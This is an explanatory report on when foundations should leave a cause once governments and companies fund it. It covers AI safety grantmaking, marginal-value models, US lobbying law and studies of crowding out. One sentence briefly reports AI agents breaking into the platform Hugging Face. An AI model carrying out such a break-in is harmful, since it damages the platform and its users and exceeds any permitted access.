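# When philanthropic funders should leave a cause after government and industry enter it

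## What it means for a funder to leave a field

Private foundations often fund work on a social problem before governments or companies do. They support the first researchers, clinics or campaign groups, and for some years their grants may be most of the money available. Sometimes the problem then becomes a public concern. Government agencies budget for it, companies start their own programmes, richer donors take an interest, and the foundation ends up supplying a small fraction of the total funding. It then has to decide whether its next grant would do more good in the same field or elsewhere.

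Funders of AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, face this choice now. The Long-Term Future Fund, a pool of donations run from within the Centre for Effective Altruism (a charity that promotes using evidence to decide how to do good), began making grants in 2017, when few others funded the field. It has made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the announcement of its successor. In November 2025 a much larger funder, Coefficient Giving, gave $36 million to a single research group, Redwood Research, which is more than the older fund's lifetime total, as Smith reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts Coefficient's expected giving to the field in 2026 at about $1 billion.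 It lists another $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI and gave the field nothing in 2025. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund announced its closure in August 2026, though their reasons were mixed.

### The terms of the decision

*Mainstreaming* happens when governments, companies or large donors enter a field and outspend its early funders, as has happened in AI safety. A funder *exits* a field when it decides to stop making grants there, as when a foundation pays its last malaria grant and closes its malaria programme. A foundation that stops funding bed nets and starts funding malaria vaccine research has moved to another *niche*, a part of the field with its own grantees and willing funders, but has not exited the field.

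Niches matter because a field can have plenty of resources overall while some of its niches have few. An essay from the effective altruism community makes this point in its title, *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*. The fewer resources a problem receives, the more neglected it is. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, measures this by counting the people or dollars now devoted to the problem. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that the organisation spends less than it might on the health of American democracy partly because that cause is less neglected than others.

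Funders want to know the *marginal value* of their money, which is the good done by the next dollar rather than the average good done by all the dollars so far. Neglectedness is only a rough guide to it. The first HIV testing clinic in a city may find hundreds of infections that would have gone unnoticed, and the twentieth may find a handful, while the average across all twenty still looks excellent. A foundation that reviews its own record sees mostly the average. Neglectedness can also mislead in both directions, since a problem with almost no money may have nobody competent to receive a grant, and a well-funded field may contain work that none of its wealthy funders will support.

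The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the grant. If a health ministry was about to open a clinic anyway, the foundation's grant made it open sooner and perhaps did nothing else. Berger, who runs the organisation that funded Redwood, was asked whether groups like it would exist without philanthropy, and he said they clearly would not. He has a stake in the answer, but the question is the right one to ask about any early grant. It gets harder to answer as other funders arrive, because any of them might have made the grant instead.

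New funding from one source can also cause others to give less, which is called *crowding out*. For example, a shelter's private donors might give less after it wins a government contract because they conclude that it no longer needs them. *Crowding in* is the opposite effect, in which new funding causes others to give more, as when a foundation pays for a successful trial and a ministry then pays to extend the treatment nationwide. An early funder can cause either effect or respond to it. When it leaves, other funders may give more to replace its money, or they may conclude that the work was never worth much.

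### Four responses that go by the name of exit

Foundation staff use the word "exit" loosely. *Foundation Exits* (Behrens and Gordillo, 2019), a survey for a philanthropy research centre in Michigan, applies it to leaving a field, an initiative or a single grantee. Of the 17 foundations that completed the survey, 15 had left some body of work while still making grants in other areas. Such a foundation may have abandoned a cause for good or may have rearranged its programmes, and the two have different consequences.

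A funder can end all its grants in a field that has gone mainstream. This frees the most money for other causes, but the funder also loses the most expertise and contacts, because the staff who know the field leave or move to other work and grantees stop getting in touch.

A funder can instead move to another niche within the field. Coefficient did something like this in September 2026. According to Manifund, it passed its funding for career changes into AI safety to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, and five days later opened a call for founders of new safety organisations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million. The field kept its largest funder, but people seeking career grants had to apply elsewhere. For grantees in the abandoned niche, such a move can be as final as a full exit. Whether it harms them depends on whether another organisation takes over the funding,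 as BlueDot did.

The funder may also stay in the field but fund different work. A foundation that used to pay a clinic's nurses can, once the government pays them, fund lawyers for patients the clinic turns away, or analysts who check whether the ministry spends what it promised. Governments and companies that enter a field have little reason to fund scrutiny of themselves. When AI agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyse the breach, which was possible because philanthropic money had built Redwood years earlier. Such scrutiny requires some distance from the people being examined. Coefficient, which also invests in AI and biosecurity companies, said in October 2026 that by default it donates the resulting shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in companies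 its policy grants might affect.

Finally, a funder can keep a small presence, such as one programme officer who makes a few modest grants a year and attends the meetings where other funders compare plans. The funder will then notice if the new money leaves, and can return without starting from nothing. This need not take many staff. By Manifund's count, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps, has made more than 150 grants since September 2023 with about one full-time employee. The risk is that the funder keeps the programme going out of habit when it is too small to affect the field.

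Strictly speaking, a funder leaves a field only when it ends its grants there. A foundation that asks whether to leave before considering the three other options has skipped a step, and a critic who accuses it of abandoning a field may be mistaking a change of niche for an exit.

### What each kind of funder can pay for

Government and industry money is rarely an exact substitute for foundation money, because foundations, governments and companies answer to different people. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, writes in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that companies go out of business if nobody wants what they sell, and officials can lose the next election if voters dislike how they spend tax money. He adds that foundations have neither customers nor voters, and that the organisations that know their work best seldom criticise them because they depend on foundation grants.

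Reich means this mainly as a complaint about unaccountable power, which he notes taxpayers subsidise. But the same freedom lets foundations pay for things that businesses and governments avoid. In an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013), he gives two arguments for foundations in a democracy. The "discovery argument" is that they can make longer-term and riskier bets on social policy than businesses or elected officials can. The "pluralism argument" is that they weaken government orthodoxy by spreading out the power to decide what counts as a public good and who receives it.

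The two defences lead to opposite conclusions once a field goes mainstream. If a foundation's purpose was discovery, the arrival of a government programme suggests that the discovery is over and the foundation should look for the next one. But a foundation that was there to support pluralism has a reason to stay, because the field now has an official view and somebody needs to be able to fund the dissenters.

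Unlike foundations, governments can raise taxes, run services for a whole population for decades, and write rules that people must obey. But they are slow and handle unpopular causes poorly. Berger told Smith that philanthropy is naturally suited to causes that have a strong ethical argument but no voting majority or market behind them. He also said that the government AI safety institutes in the US, Britain and elsewhere have had trouble keeping staff, so a public body with the right mandate may still leave part of its job undone. Companies can move quickly and know their own products better than any outsider. They pay for work that protects or improves those products, but are poorly placed to fund work that might conclude a product should not be sold.

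Falling sales push a company out of a market, and a legislature can cut a public programme. Because foundations lack this accountability, nothing comparable pushes them out of a field that no longer needs them, or stops them from leaving one that does. Their own trustees and staff have to make the decision.

In the United States, tax law narrows the options further. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a Congressional Research Service report, describes the main legal forms. Section 501(c)(3) of the tax code covers charitable organisations and divides them into public charities, which have many sources of money, and private foundations, which have few and face stricter rules. Section 501(c)(4) covers "social welfare" organisations, including many advocacy groups.

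| | Private foundation, 501(c)(3) | Public charity, 501(c)(3) | Social welfare organisation, 501(c)(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can donors deduct gifts from taxable income? | Yes | Yes | Generally no |
| Lobbying on legislation | Subject to a tax that works as a ban | Allowed within limits | Unlimited |
| Election campaigns | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed if not the primary activity |

Lobbying here means contacting legislators about a law, urging the public to contact them, or arguing for or against the law's adoption. A private foundation that spends money on lobbying generally owes a tax of 20% of the amount, and a further 100% if it does not correct the spending in time. Public charities can lobby more freely. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, those that choose to have their lobbying measured by expenditure can spend on it 20% of the first $500,000 they spend on their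 charitable purposes and falling percentages of the rest, up to $1 million a year. A charity that spends $2 million a year could spend $250,000 of it on lobbying without penalty.

A private foundation also cannot get around the rule by paying a 501(c)(4) to lobby for it. According to Alliance for Justice's *Can a Private Foundation Make a Grant to a Non Public Charity* (2024), the foundation may support such a group's charitable work but not its lobbying or voter registration. It must also track how the grantee spends the money, obtain full reports and pass the details to the tax authorities. A private foundation may, however, support a public charity that lobbies, as long as it does not earmark the grant for lobbying, and the charity may then lobby within its own limits. The foundation may also pay for public discussion of the problem itself, as long as the discussion does not address a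 specific bill. In an example from the IRS's *Taxable expenditures*, a foundation may pay for public debate about pollution while Congress is considering pollution bills.

These rules matter more once a government supplies most of a field's money, because the largest sums then depend on budget votes and statutes. A private foundation must pay the tax if it campaigns for a bill or earmarks a grant for such a campaign, though it can support public charities that do some lobbying. An individual can fund lobbying without those limits by donating to a 501(c)(4) and giving up the tax deduction. A foundation that plans to move from services to advocacy therefore needs to check how much of that advocacy it can legally fund and whether the field has other donors for the rest.

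Some work can also stay short of money in a field with billions in funding simply because large institutions find it awkward to pay for. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* says that many of the Long-Term Future Fund's most exciting grants went to individuals, to for-profit companies or to work close to policy, and that these took disproportionate time and created legal risk for the fund's host. The fund's manager had begun to choose grants partly to suit the host's operations.

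### Leaving because the field has filled

Most exits have little to do with the arrival of other funders. Foundations surveyed by Behrens and Gordillo said they left most often because their finances, leadership or priorities had changed. The survey was small and covered only one association's members, so the ranking is only suggestive. But Bell, Teleki and Vazquez, who work at three US philanthropies, give similar reasons in *When Shift Happens, What Does It Mean for Philanthropy to Leave Well?* (2026): new strategies, tighter budgets, political openings that close, a change of leader, or a decision to spend the whole endowment. They add that funders hope to leave once they have met their goals, but that social problems are rarely "solved". Planned closure has also become more common. By one estimate that Behrens and Gordillo cite, about 19% of US family foundations created between 2010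 and 2014 planned to spend all their money and close, compared with 3% of those created before 1970.

A foundation that is closing will leave a field whether or not anyone replaces it, and one whose new president has lost interest in the cause may do the same. Those decisions do not depend on the state of the field, though the damage they cause does. A funder that leaves because others have entered is claiming that they now cover the work well enough for the next dollar to do more good elsewhere, and evidence can support or refute that claim. Funders can also use it as a respectable excuse when they have other motives. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the funder would have left if the new money had never come.

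The Long-Term Future Fund shows how hard it can be to tell whether a funder has left a field. When it announced its closure, the fund said that other grantmakers now run large programmes in the areas where it was once nearly alone. It also said that its managers had other valuable things to do, doubted that more hours spent evaluating grants was what the field most needed, and no longer wanted to work within their host's legal constraints. The remaining money was to stay in the field, with about $2.8 million going to existing applicants and similar projects and about $0.9 million to the Transformative AI Fund, a successor under the same host whose founders say the field could use several times as much as they have. Although a well-known fund closed and its managers changed roles, early projects could still get small grants, and by the strict definition nobody exited AI safety.

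This report uses HIV, needle exchange in Romania, biosecurity and climate as precedents because they include funders who left well, funders whose exit left gaps, and funders who were right to stay. It then covers AI safety, where funders are now deciding whether to leave.

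## How to compare staying with leaving

Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes how Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, aims to equalise marginal returns across causes. If another dollar would do more good in one cause than in another, the funder moves it there. In most causes, each further dollar does less good than the last, so the better cause loses its advantage as it receives more money. The funder stops moving money when another dollar would do as much good in either cause.

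The organisation sets a bar for its global health work, measured in units of good. One unit is the benefit of giving $1 to someone with an income of $50,000. In 2021 the bar was about 1,000 units per dollar spent, equivalent to buying a year of healthy life for $100. For a funder considering leaving a field, the bar represents the good its money could do elsewhere. The funder should leave if nothing it can still fund in the field meets the bar.

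### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Funders can rarely estimate marginal value directly in an unfamiliar field, so they look for signs of it. Wiblin (2016), in *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care*, credits the three usual signs to GiveWell, the charity evaluator that helped start Open Philanthropy. Importance is how many people a problem affects and how badly. Tractability is how much progress a funder could make on it. Neglectedness, in Oehlsen's version, covers the attention a problem gets now and is likely to get later without the funder, so a credible government pledge makes a field less neglected before any money arrives.

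Oehlsen's example is lead poisoning, which by one estimate kills about 900,000 people a year. Philanthropists spent roughly 45 cents on it for each year of healthy life lost, about a hundredth of the figure for malaria or tuberculosis. Lead poisoning also looked tractable. After researchers and officials in Bangladesh acted against traders who brightened turmeric with a lead compound, the share of contaminated samples fell from 47% in 2019 to zero in 2021.

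80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns the three signs into a formula:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The three factors are importance, tractability and neglectedness. An extra $1 million increases funding by 10% in a field with $10 million but by 0.1% in one with $1 billion, so neglectedness is inversely proportional to total spending.

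The middle terms cancel, which leaves good done per extra dollar on both sides. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, complained that one could equally multiply and divide by the number of dragons in Westeros. A reader replied that the pieces are easier to estimate and compare than the whole. For example, two health programmes may do similar good but differ greatly in how much more money they can use. The reply is a fair defence of the formula as a checklist. But the formula is true however returns change as funding grows, as *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out, so it cannot by itself predict what more money will do.

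### Why neglectedness is only a proxy

Other funders may have good reasons for neglecting a cause. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* models a world in which all donors share the same values and information. They move money to the best opportunities until every cause they fund offers the same marginal value. Neglectedness then doesn't predict marginal value among funded causes, and unfunded causes offer the least. 80,000 Hours partly agrees, saying that neglectedness is a good sign only if others neglect the problem for bad reasons. It thinks bad reasons are common because, for example, most people give little weight to future generations. Oehlsen likewise suspects that donors overlook lead exposure partly because its victims live mostly in poorer countries.

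An early funder should ask why the new funders chose the projects they did. A health ministry that shares a foundation's aims will probably fund the best clinics first, so the clinics it passes over may not merit funding. A company that entered for the publicity, however, may have left excellent clinics without funds.

The size of the problem matters too. 80,000 Hours had listed some $8 billion a year of US government spending on climate change as an argument against working on it. A reader of *Against neglectedness* objected that, for all anyone knew, the field could use $10 billion before returns began to diminish.

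Early money can also do less good than later money, because the first funders have to pay set-up costs. Šimčikas (2020) argues in *A cause can be too neglected* that a funder should look at what further money could do once those costs are paid. For example, before GiveWell existed, a donor who wanted to find the best global health charity had to pay for the research or guess.

Wiblin worries about double counting. A neglected problem scores well on neglectedness, then on importance because nobody has reduced it, then on tractability because nobody has tried the obvious solutions. He suggests asking how important and tractable the problem would be if nobody were working on it, and counting current spending only once. One reader found this odd because it splits an overall judgement into parts and loses some information when recombining them. The objection is strong when a funder already knows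 the value of its next grant, as a foundation with ten years in a field often does. Such a foundation should trust that knowledge over a score.

In *Strategic Cause Selection*, Coefficient Giving, the framework's best-known user, puts less weight on neglectedness and more on importance than it did a decade ago. It says that funders with expertise can find valuable openings in crowded fields, but it still treats the arrival of other funders as a reason to re-evaluate a programme. It may then expand the programme, spin it out, or wind it down with support for grantees.

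### Marginal value in each niche

A simple model shows why a field's total budget is a poor guide to exit. Suppose returns are *logarithmic*, meaning that each doubling of spending buys the same additional good. The value of the next dollar in niche *i* is then

*k<sub>i</sub>* ÷ *S<sub>i</sub>*

where *S<sub>i</sub>* is everyone's spending in the niche and *k<sub>i</sub>* combines its importance and tractability. If spending doubles while *k<sub>i</sub>* stays the same, the next dollar does half as much good.

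Suppose a field has $100 million, with $80 million going to one niche and $20 million to another, and then receives another $900 million. Early funders have balanced their grants well, so before the new money arrives, the next dollar does 5 units of good in either niche, compared with 1 unit outside the field.

| | Spending in large niche | Next dollar there | Spending in small niche | Next dollar there |
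|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $80 million | 5 units | $20 million | 5 units |
| New money spreads evenly | $800 million | 0.5 units | $200 million | 0.5 units |
| New money all enters large niche | $980 million | 0.41 units | $20 million | 5 units |

The field ends up with $1 billion in both cases. If the new money spreads in proportion to existing budgets, marginal value drops to a tenth of its old level in every niche, and the early funders should leave. If it all goes to the large niche, marginal value there drops to about 8% of its old level. A dollar in the small niche still does five times as much good as a dollar outside the field, so the early funders should move to the small niche.

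Philanthropic funders can move only so much money into the small niche, because their own money also crowds it. The niche could absorb another $80 million before the next dollar there did no more good than a dollar spent elsewhere. The case for staying also depends on the niche being as good as it looked. If the new funders avoided it because they knew that its methods work only a fifth as well as everyone had assumed, the next dollar there does 1 unit of good, and there is no longer a reason to stay.

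### When another funder would have paid

The *displacement rate*, *d*, is the share of a grant that other funders would have paid if the foundation had not made it. The grant adds only (1 − *d*) of its amount to the niche, but it also frees the displaced funder's money for something else. The value of each dollar is

(1 − *d*) × value in the niche + *d* × value of what the displaced funder pays for instead

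Suppose a foundation gives to the small niche above, and a ministry would otherwise have paid 60% of the grant. The ministry puts the money it saves into the large niche, where a dollar does 0.41 units of good. Each foundation dollar then does about 2.25 units of good, well above the 1 unit it would do outside the cause. If the ministry would have paid 90%, each foundation dollar does only 0.87 units, so the foundation would do more good by leaving. Staying and leaving do equal good when the ministry would have paid about 87%.

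High displacement does no harm if the other funder spends the freed money equally well. If the ministry would spend it on another clinic in the small niche, the niche keeps the full value of the grant. Unless the freed money would leave the niche, a funder that has already counted the ministry's budget in *S<sub>i</sub>* makes a version of Wiblin's mistake if it also discounts its grant because the ministry might have paid.

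The presence of many funders does not prove that displacement is high. A reader of *Against neglectedness* argued that someone else in a crowded field would probably have done the same work anyway. The reply was that the chance of this depends on how much of the available work the field already covers. For example, a large field that has filled a third of its openings has a larger share of its work left to do than a small field that has filled half.

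Displacement also affects the cause the foundation would move to. If half of its grants there would replace other funders' money, and that money then did no good, a dollar there does 0.5 units of good rather than 1. Staying, at 0.87 units, then does more good than leaving. Funders tend to know the other donors in their current field far better than those in the field they plan to enter, so they can easily discount for displacement in the current field but not in the new one.

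### When the new money might leave

The comparison so far assumes that the new funders stay permanently. Suppose instead that the main new funder has a 20% chance of withdrawing each year, and that a foundation would gain 5 units of good a year by moving its money to another cause. If the new funder withdrew after the foundation had left, the field would lose 30 units that the foundation could have saved by staying. The expected loss is 20% of 30, or 6 units a year, which is more than the gain of 5. On average, the new funder would stay for five years, so the foundation would gain 25 units before the field lost 30.

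The choice changes if the foundation can keep a small presence. Suppose one programme officer and a few grants use up 1 of the 5 units gained, and the officer's contacts let the foundation return fast enough to cut the loss from 30 units to 10. The table gives the expected yearly result of each choice relative to keeping the whole programme.

| Yearly chance of withdrawal | Full exit | Small presence | Keep whole programme |
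|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +4.4 | +3.8 | 0 |
| 20% | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| 50% | −10 | −1 | 0 |

With these numbers, full exit is best when the chance of withdrawal is below 5%, and keeping the whole programme is best when it is above 40%. Between those figures, the small presence is best because it costs little and prevents most of the loss. This would not hold if its officer had too little money or standing to restart anything.

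The 30-unit figure deserves the most suspicion. It should include only damage the foundation could have prevented by staying. A foundation that gives $5 million a year cannot replace a $900 million government programme, and most of the harm from the programme's collapse would occur even if the foundation stayed. Staying might still save a few clinics, or the data a later government would need to restart the programme.

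Staying also lets a foundation learn more before it decides, a benefit economists call *option value*. Suppose the 20% figure averages two equally likely cases: a committed new funder with a 2% yearly chance of withdrawing and a fickle one with a 38% chance. Full exit gains 4.4 units a year if the funder is committed and loses 6.4 if it is fickle. If the foundation can tell which it faces after watching one budget cycle, it can wait until then, leave if the funder is committed, and stay if not. That plan has an expected gain of 2.2 units for each later year, compared with an expected loss of 1 from leaving at once. Waiting has no option value if the foundation would learn nothing or would ignore what it learned.

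### When mainstreaming makes the next dollar worth more

New money can raise *k<sub>i</sub>* as well as *S<sub>i</sub>*. Governments may train staff, build laboratories or collect data that make every later grant more productive. A niche that gets these benefits but not the money, such as patient advocacy in a country with a new public clinic network, becomes a better place to give. In a niche that also gets the money, the next dollar does more good than before only if *k<sub>i</sub>* rises by a larger factor than spending. If spending grows tenfold and better tools triple *k<sub>i</sub>*, the next dollar does less than a third of the good it did.

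Government and industry can also change a field's *absorptive capacity*, the amount of money its people and organisations can use before quality falls. A field with only three competent grantees may waste a fourth grant, but a government that trains thirty more teams removes that limit. If the newcomers bring money and no people, skilled workers become scarcer. One reader of *Against neglectedness* suggested treating a field's effective resources as the square root of funding multiplied by the square root of talent. On that formula, four times the funding doubles what one more skilled worker adds to effective resources. But if the good done is logarithmic in effective resources, diminishing returns exactly cancel that gain, and the extra worker is worth no more than before. New money makes talent more valuable only if the two depend on each other more tightly than in this formula, or if returns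 diminish more slowly.

In politics, the value of extra support can jump more sharply. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* notes that a law needs a majority, so if everyone's vote were known for certain, winning over another voter would achieve nothing until the decisive one. A campaign that looked hopeless for years may need only a little more support once a large party takes up its cause. Coefficient Giving found such changes hard to predict and now puts less weight on tractability, since a problem that looks intractable in a programme's second year may become tractable by the fifth. It cites its early support for the campaign to build more housing in American cities as an example. *Neglectedness is overrated* makes a related case for joining large social movements, where extra support can speed up change already under way.

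Government entry also creates a new opportunity for an early funder, which is to improve how the public money is spent. In the example above, the $900 million that entered the large niche does about 1,000 million units of good in total under logarithmic returns, even though its last dollar does only 0.41. A $1 million watchdog that made the programme 1% more effective would add 10 million units, or 10 for each dollar. That is twice the value of the next dollar in the field before mainstreaming. However, this estimate depends on the assumed 1%. If the watchdog improved the programme by less than 0.1%, the foundation would do better outside the field, and the improvement could easily be zero if officials ignored the watchdog's reports.

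### How much depends on logarithmic returns

The best argument for logarithmic returns comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. He imagines a field as a collection of one-off problems that vary enormously in difficulty, with harder problems no more valuable than easy ones. Suppose ten problems cost about $1 million each to solve, ten cost $10 million each and ten cost $100 million each. Researchers who start with the easiest spend $10 million on the first ten, $100 million on the next ten and $1 billion on the last. Each group does about as much good as the one before it but costs ten times as much, which is roughly what a logarithmic curve predicts. Choosing problems by their ratio of benefit to cost gives a similar pattern over the middle of the range.

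Cotton-Barratt then tried a less favourable case, in which people know nothing about the problems and work on all of them at once. With 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, doubling the resources from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut marginal value by a factor of about 1.4. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9. Under a logarithmic curve it would be 2. He suspects that the gap is partly an artefact of his model, which runs out of problems, whereas research in real fields usually raises new questions. He also warns that the logarithmic approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and it does not fit fields where one discovery is worth far more than all the others.

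The evidence that returns diminish is stronger than the evidence for any particular curve. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, finds support for logarithmic returns in drug approvals, industrial costs and the history of research. J.W. Scannell, writing for the OECD, reports that the number of new drugs approved in the US per inflation-adjusted research dollar fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, then rose slightly. But much besides spending changed over that period, and a count of drugs ignores how many patients each one helps. The choice of measure can even reverse the trend. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, yet each researcher adds some 58,000 times as many transistors a year.

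Whether the early funders should stay can depend on how quickly marginal value falls as spending grows. In Cotton-Barratt's 100-problem case, it fell roughly with the square root of spending. At that rate, if $900 million spreads evenly across the field, the next dollar does about 1.6 units of good rather than 0.5. That is more than the 1 unit available outside the field, so the early funders should stay. If marginal value falls with the square of spending, the next dollar does 0.05 units and they should leave quickly. The small niche that received none of the new money stays at 5 units in each case, because its spending has not changed.

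A funder also has to decide which spending to count. Clinics need funding every year, so annual budgets are the right measure for them. Research solves a problem once, so total spending over the years is a better measure. A research field that has spent $100 million a year for a decade has spent $1 billion in total. If new funders add $900 million in their first year, marginal value falls to about 53% of its old level, compared with 10% if calculated from annual budgets. In the running example, the next dollar is then worth 2.6 units. If the new funders keep spending, that value will eventually fall below the bar, but the early funders have some years to watch what the newcomers do.

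## How funders detect crowding out

A foundation has to infer its displacement rate from how other funders respond when someone's giving changes, because funders rarely say what they would have done otherwise. Economists have studied a closely related question for more than forty years, mostly by testing whether people give less to charities that win government grants. Their results vary too much for a foundation to rely on any single estimate. Their methods are more useful, because a foundation that makes the wrong comparison can easily conclude that its grants attract other funders' money when they actually replace it.

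### The crowd-out coefficient

The *crowd-out coefficient* is the change in one source of money for each extra dollar from another. At −1, crowding out is complete, meaning each new dollar replaces an existing one and the total stays the same. At 0, the first source does not change. A positive coefficient means crowding in.

Suppose a homeless shelter raises $400,000 a year from donors and then wins a government grant of $100,000. The next year its donors give $340,000. Dividing the $60,000 fall by the $100,000 grant gives a crowding-out coefficient of −0.6. But this assumes that donations would otherwise have stayed at $400,000, which the shelter's accounts can't show. If a housing crisis would have raised them to $430,000, the grant cost the shelter $90,000 in donations and the coefficient is −0.9. If a local factory closure would have reduced them to $340,000 anyway, the coefficient is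 0.

When the new dollar is the foundation's own, a coefficient of −0.6 corresponds to a displacement rate of 60%.

In the simplest theory the coefficient is −1, meaning that private donations fall by one dollar for each dollar of government grants. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni 2019) explains that donors who care only about how much a charity can spend will cut their gifts by the amount they are taxed to support it. Donors who enjoy giving, or who want others to see them give, will cut less.

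### Whose money displaces whose

Most of the research is about government money displacing private donors. This matters to a foundation because a grantee with a new public contract may lose other income and become more dependent on the government than anyone intended.

Private donations can also displace government funding. A legislature may cut a university's budget after a year of large alumni gifts. *Crowding-out or crowding-in* (de Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking) cites two studies of American higher education in which private gifts had this effect. An early funder that stays after a ministry enters the cause should worry most about this form of crowding out.

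One foundation can displace another, but de Wit and colleagues note that research on how foundations, companies and households affect each other's giving is rare. The nearest evidence is *Crowding Out Charitable Contributions in Canada*, in which Andreoni and Payne found that when a charity won a government grant, other charities gave it less, while gifts from individuals barely changed. They suggest that foundations know more than individual donors about the groups they support. If so, foundations probably respond to each other's grants too, because they can see when someone else has filled a gap.

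Finally, companies can hire away people whom grants would have employed. No funder gives less, so the coefficient in dollars may be 0, but each grant buys less work. A $3 million grant employs 30 researchers at $100,000 each. If companies push salaries to $150,000, the same grant employs 20, a third fewer. A foundation that tracks only funding would miss this loss.

### Why raw correlations mislead

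After an earthquake, governments and private donors both give more to the Red Cross. The earthquake causes both increases, but someone comparing the two sums might conclude that government grants attract donations. The same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever a problem gets worse or a charity gets better. A foundation that cites the millions its grantees raised from others after its first grant may only have picked groups that other funders were already about to support.

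Economists try to remove this bias with an *instrument*, something that changes the size of a charity's grants but has no other effect on its donors. *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) uses the tax returns of 8,062 American charities from 1985 to 2002, including shelters, food banks and job-training groups. When each charity was compared with itself over time, an extra dollar of government grants went with 2.5 cents more in donations, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The paper then uses the seniority of each state's members of Congress as an instrument, because seniority affects how much federal money reaches a state but should not otherwise affect how much people donate. Counting only the differences in grants that seniority could predict, each extra dollar of grants reduced donations by 76 cents.

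The better method changed the coefficient from about 0 to −0.76, but it also made the estimate much less precise, and the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.2 to −1.3. The estimate also depended on which charities were included. It was −0.55 without crime and legal charities, and −1.26 with environmental ones added. The instrument was fairly weak, and more seniority unexpectedly went with smaller grants. The study is good evidence that the raw correlation was wrong, but weaker evidence that grants generally crowd out three quarters of their value in donations.

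Its most useful finding for a foundation is that donations fell because charities cut back on fundraising, rather than because donors withdrew on their own. For each dollar of grants, charities spent 14 cents less on fundraising, and each dollar of fundraising had been bringing in about $5.64. The cut therefore lost them about 80 cents in donations, slightly more than the whole fall. Andreoni explains that most charities set a target for the year and stop raising money once they reach it, even if another dollar of fundraising would still bring in several more. Rating agencies that disapprove of fundraising costs encourage this.

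Andreoni and Payne suggest that governments could limit this kind of crowding out by requiring charities to keep up their fundraising as a condition of a grant, and a foundation could do the same. A grantee that has few other donors because it cut back on fundraising may be able to find them again, so a foundation that is thinking of leaving should ask when the grantee last tried to raise money from others.

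### What near-miss applicants reveal

Funders can also avoid the bias by comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with applicants who narrowly lost. The two groups should be alike in most respects, so later differences between them probably come from the grant.

*Do grants to charities crowd out other income?* (Andreoni, Payne and Smith, 2014) examines 5,071 applications to a British programme that gave National Lottery money to charities between 2002 and 2005. Assessors scored each application on seven criteria, and committees then chose the winners without a fixed passing score. At many meetings, an application lost to a lower-scoring one because the committee wanted a balance of regions or causes, or because that day's budget was tight. The paper compares how winners' and losers' incomes changed after the decision, first for all applicants and then for those whose scores could have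 led to either outcome.

Each crowd-out coefficient in the table is their estimate of the rise in a charity's total income minus the grant. Small charities had incomes of £10,000 to £100,000 a year, and medium ones £100,000 to £1 million.

| | First three years | All five years |
|---|---|---|
| Small charities, all applicants | −0.12 | 0.01 |
| Small charities, close decisions | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| Medium charities, all applicants | −0.07 | +0.64 |
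| Medium charities, close decisions | −0.52 | +0.11 |

Only the −0.52 differs clearly from zero. Small charities that lost out on a lottery grant never made up the money elsewhere, so the lottery displaced almost no other funders. For medium charities, the result depended on when it was measured. After three years, those that had narrowly won grants seemed to have lost other income worth about half of each grant, but after five years they had caught up. Part of the early gap may be grant money that had not yet arrived, since payments could run for up to three years.

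The study found no clear increase or decrease in income for charities with annual incomes above £1 million. This is not evidence of full crowding out. For charities with incomes above £5 million, the typical grant was less than 1% of annual income, too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

The British grants usually paid for new projects, which may explain why they displaced less than the American ones. They also seem to have kept some charities open. With other characteristics held constant, charities that won grants were about 27% less likely at any given time to disappear from the official register's income data, which suggests that more of the unsuccessful applicants had closed. A comparison of surviving charities therefore leaves out some of the unsuccessful applicants that suffered most.

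### Why laboratory and field results differ

De Wit and Bekkers (2017), in *Government support and charitable donations*, combined earlier studies and found that about two thirds of the estimates were negative, indicating crowding out, and one third were positive. The results differed by method, with an average coefficient of −0.64 in experiments and +0.06 in data from real charities and donors.

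In a typical experiment, researchers give participants a small sum to divide between themselves and a common cause, then tax them and give the proceeds to the cause. Participants know how much the tax contributes, and only a few other people are giving. Real donors seldom know how much government money a charity gets, as de Wit and colleagues point out, so they can hardly react to it. Experiments therefore probably overstate crowding out. The average from field studies probably understates it, because raw correlations like the earthquake example pull the estimated effect on donations upwards.

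A foundation mostly wants to know how other foundations and ministries behave, and laboratory experiments may be the better guide to that. A small field may have only five programme officers, who know who funds whom and often the exact amounts. Their situation is much closer to the experiment than to that of a household deciding whether to answer a charity's letter. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but a funder with a few well-informed peers has more reason to expect displacement than one whose grantees rely on the public.

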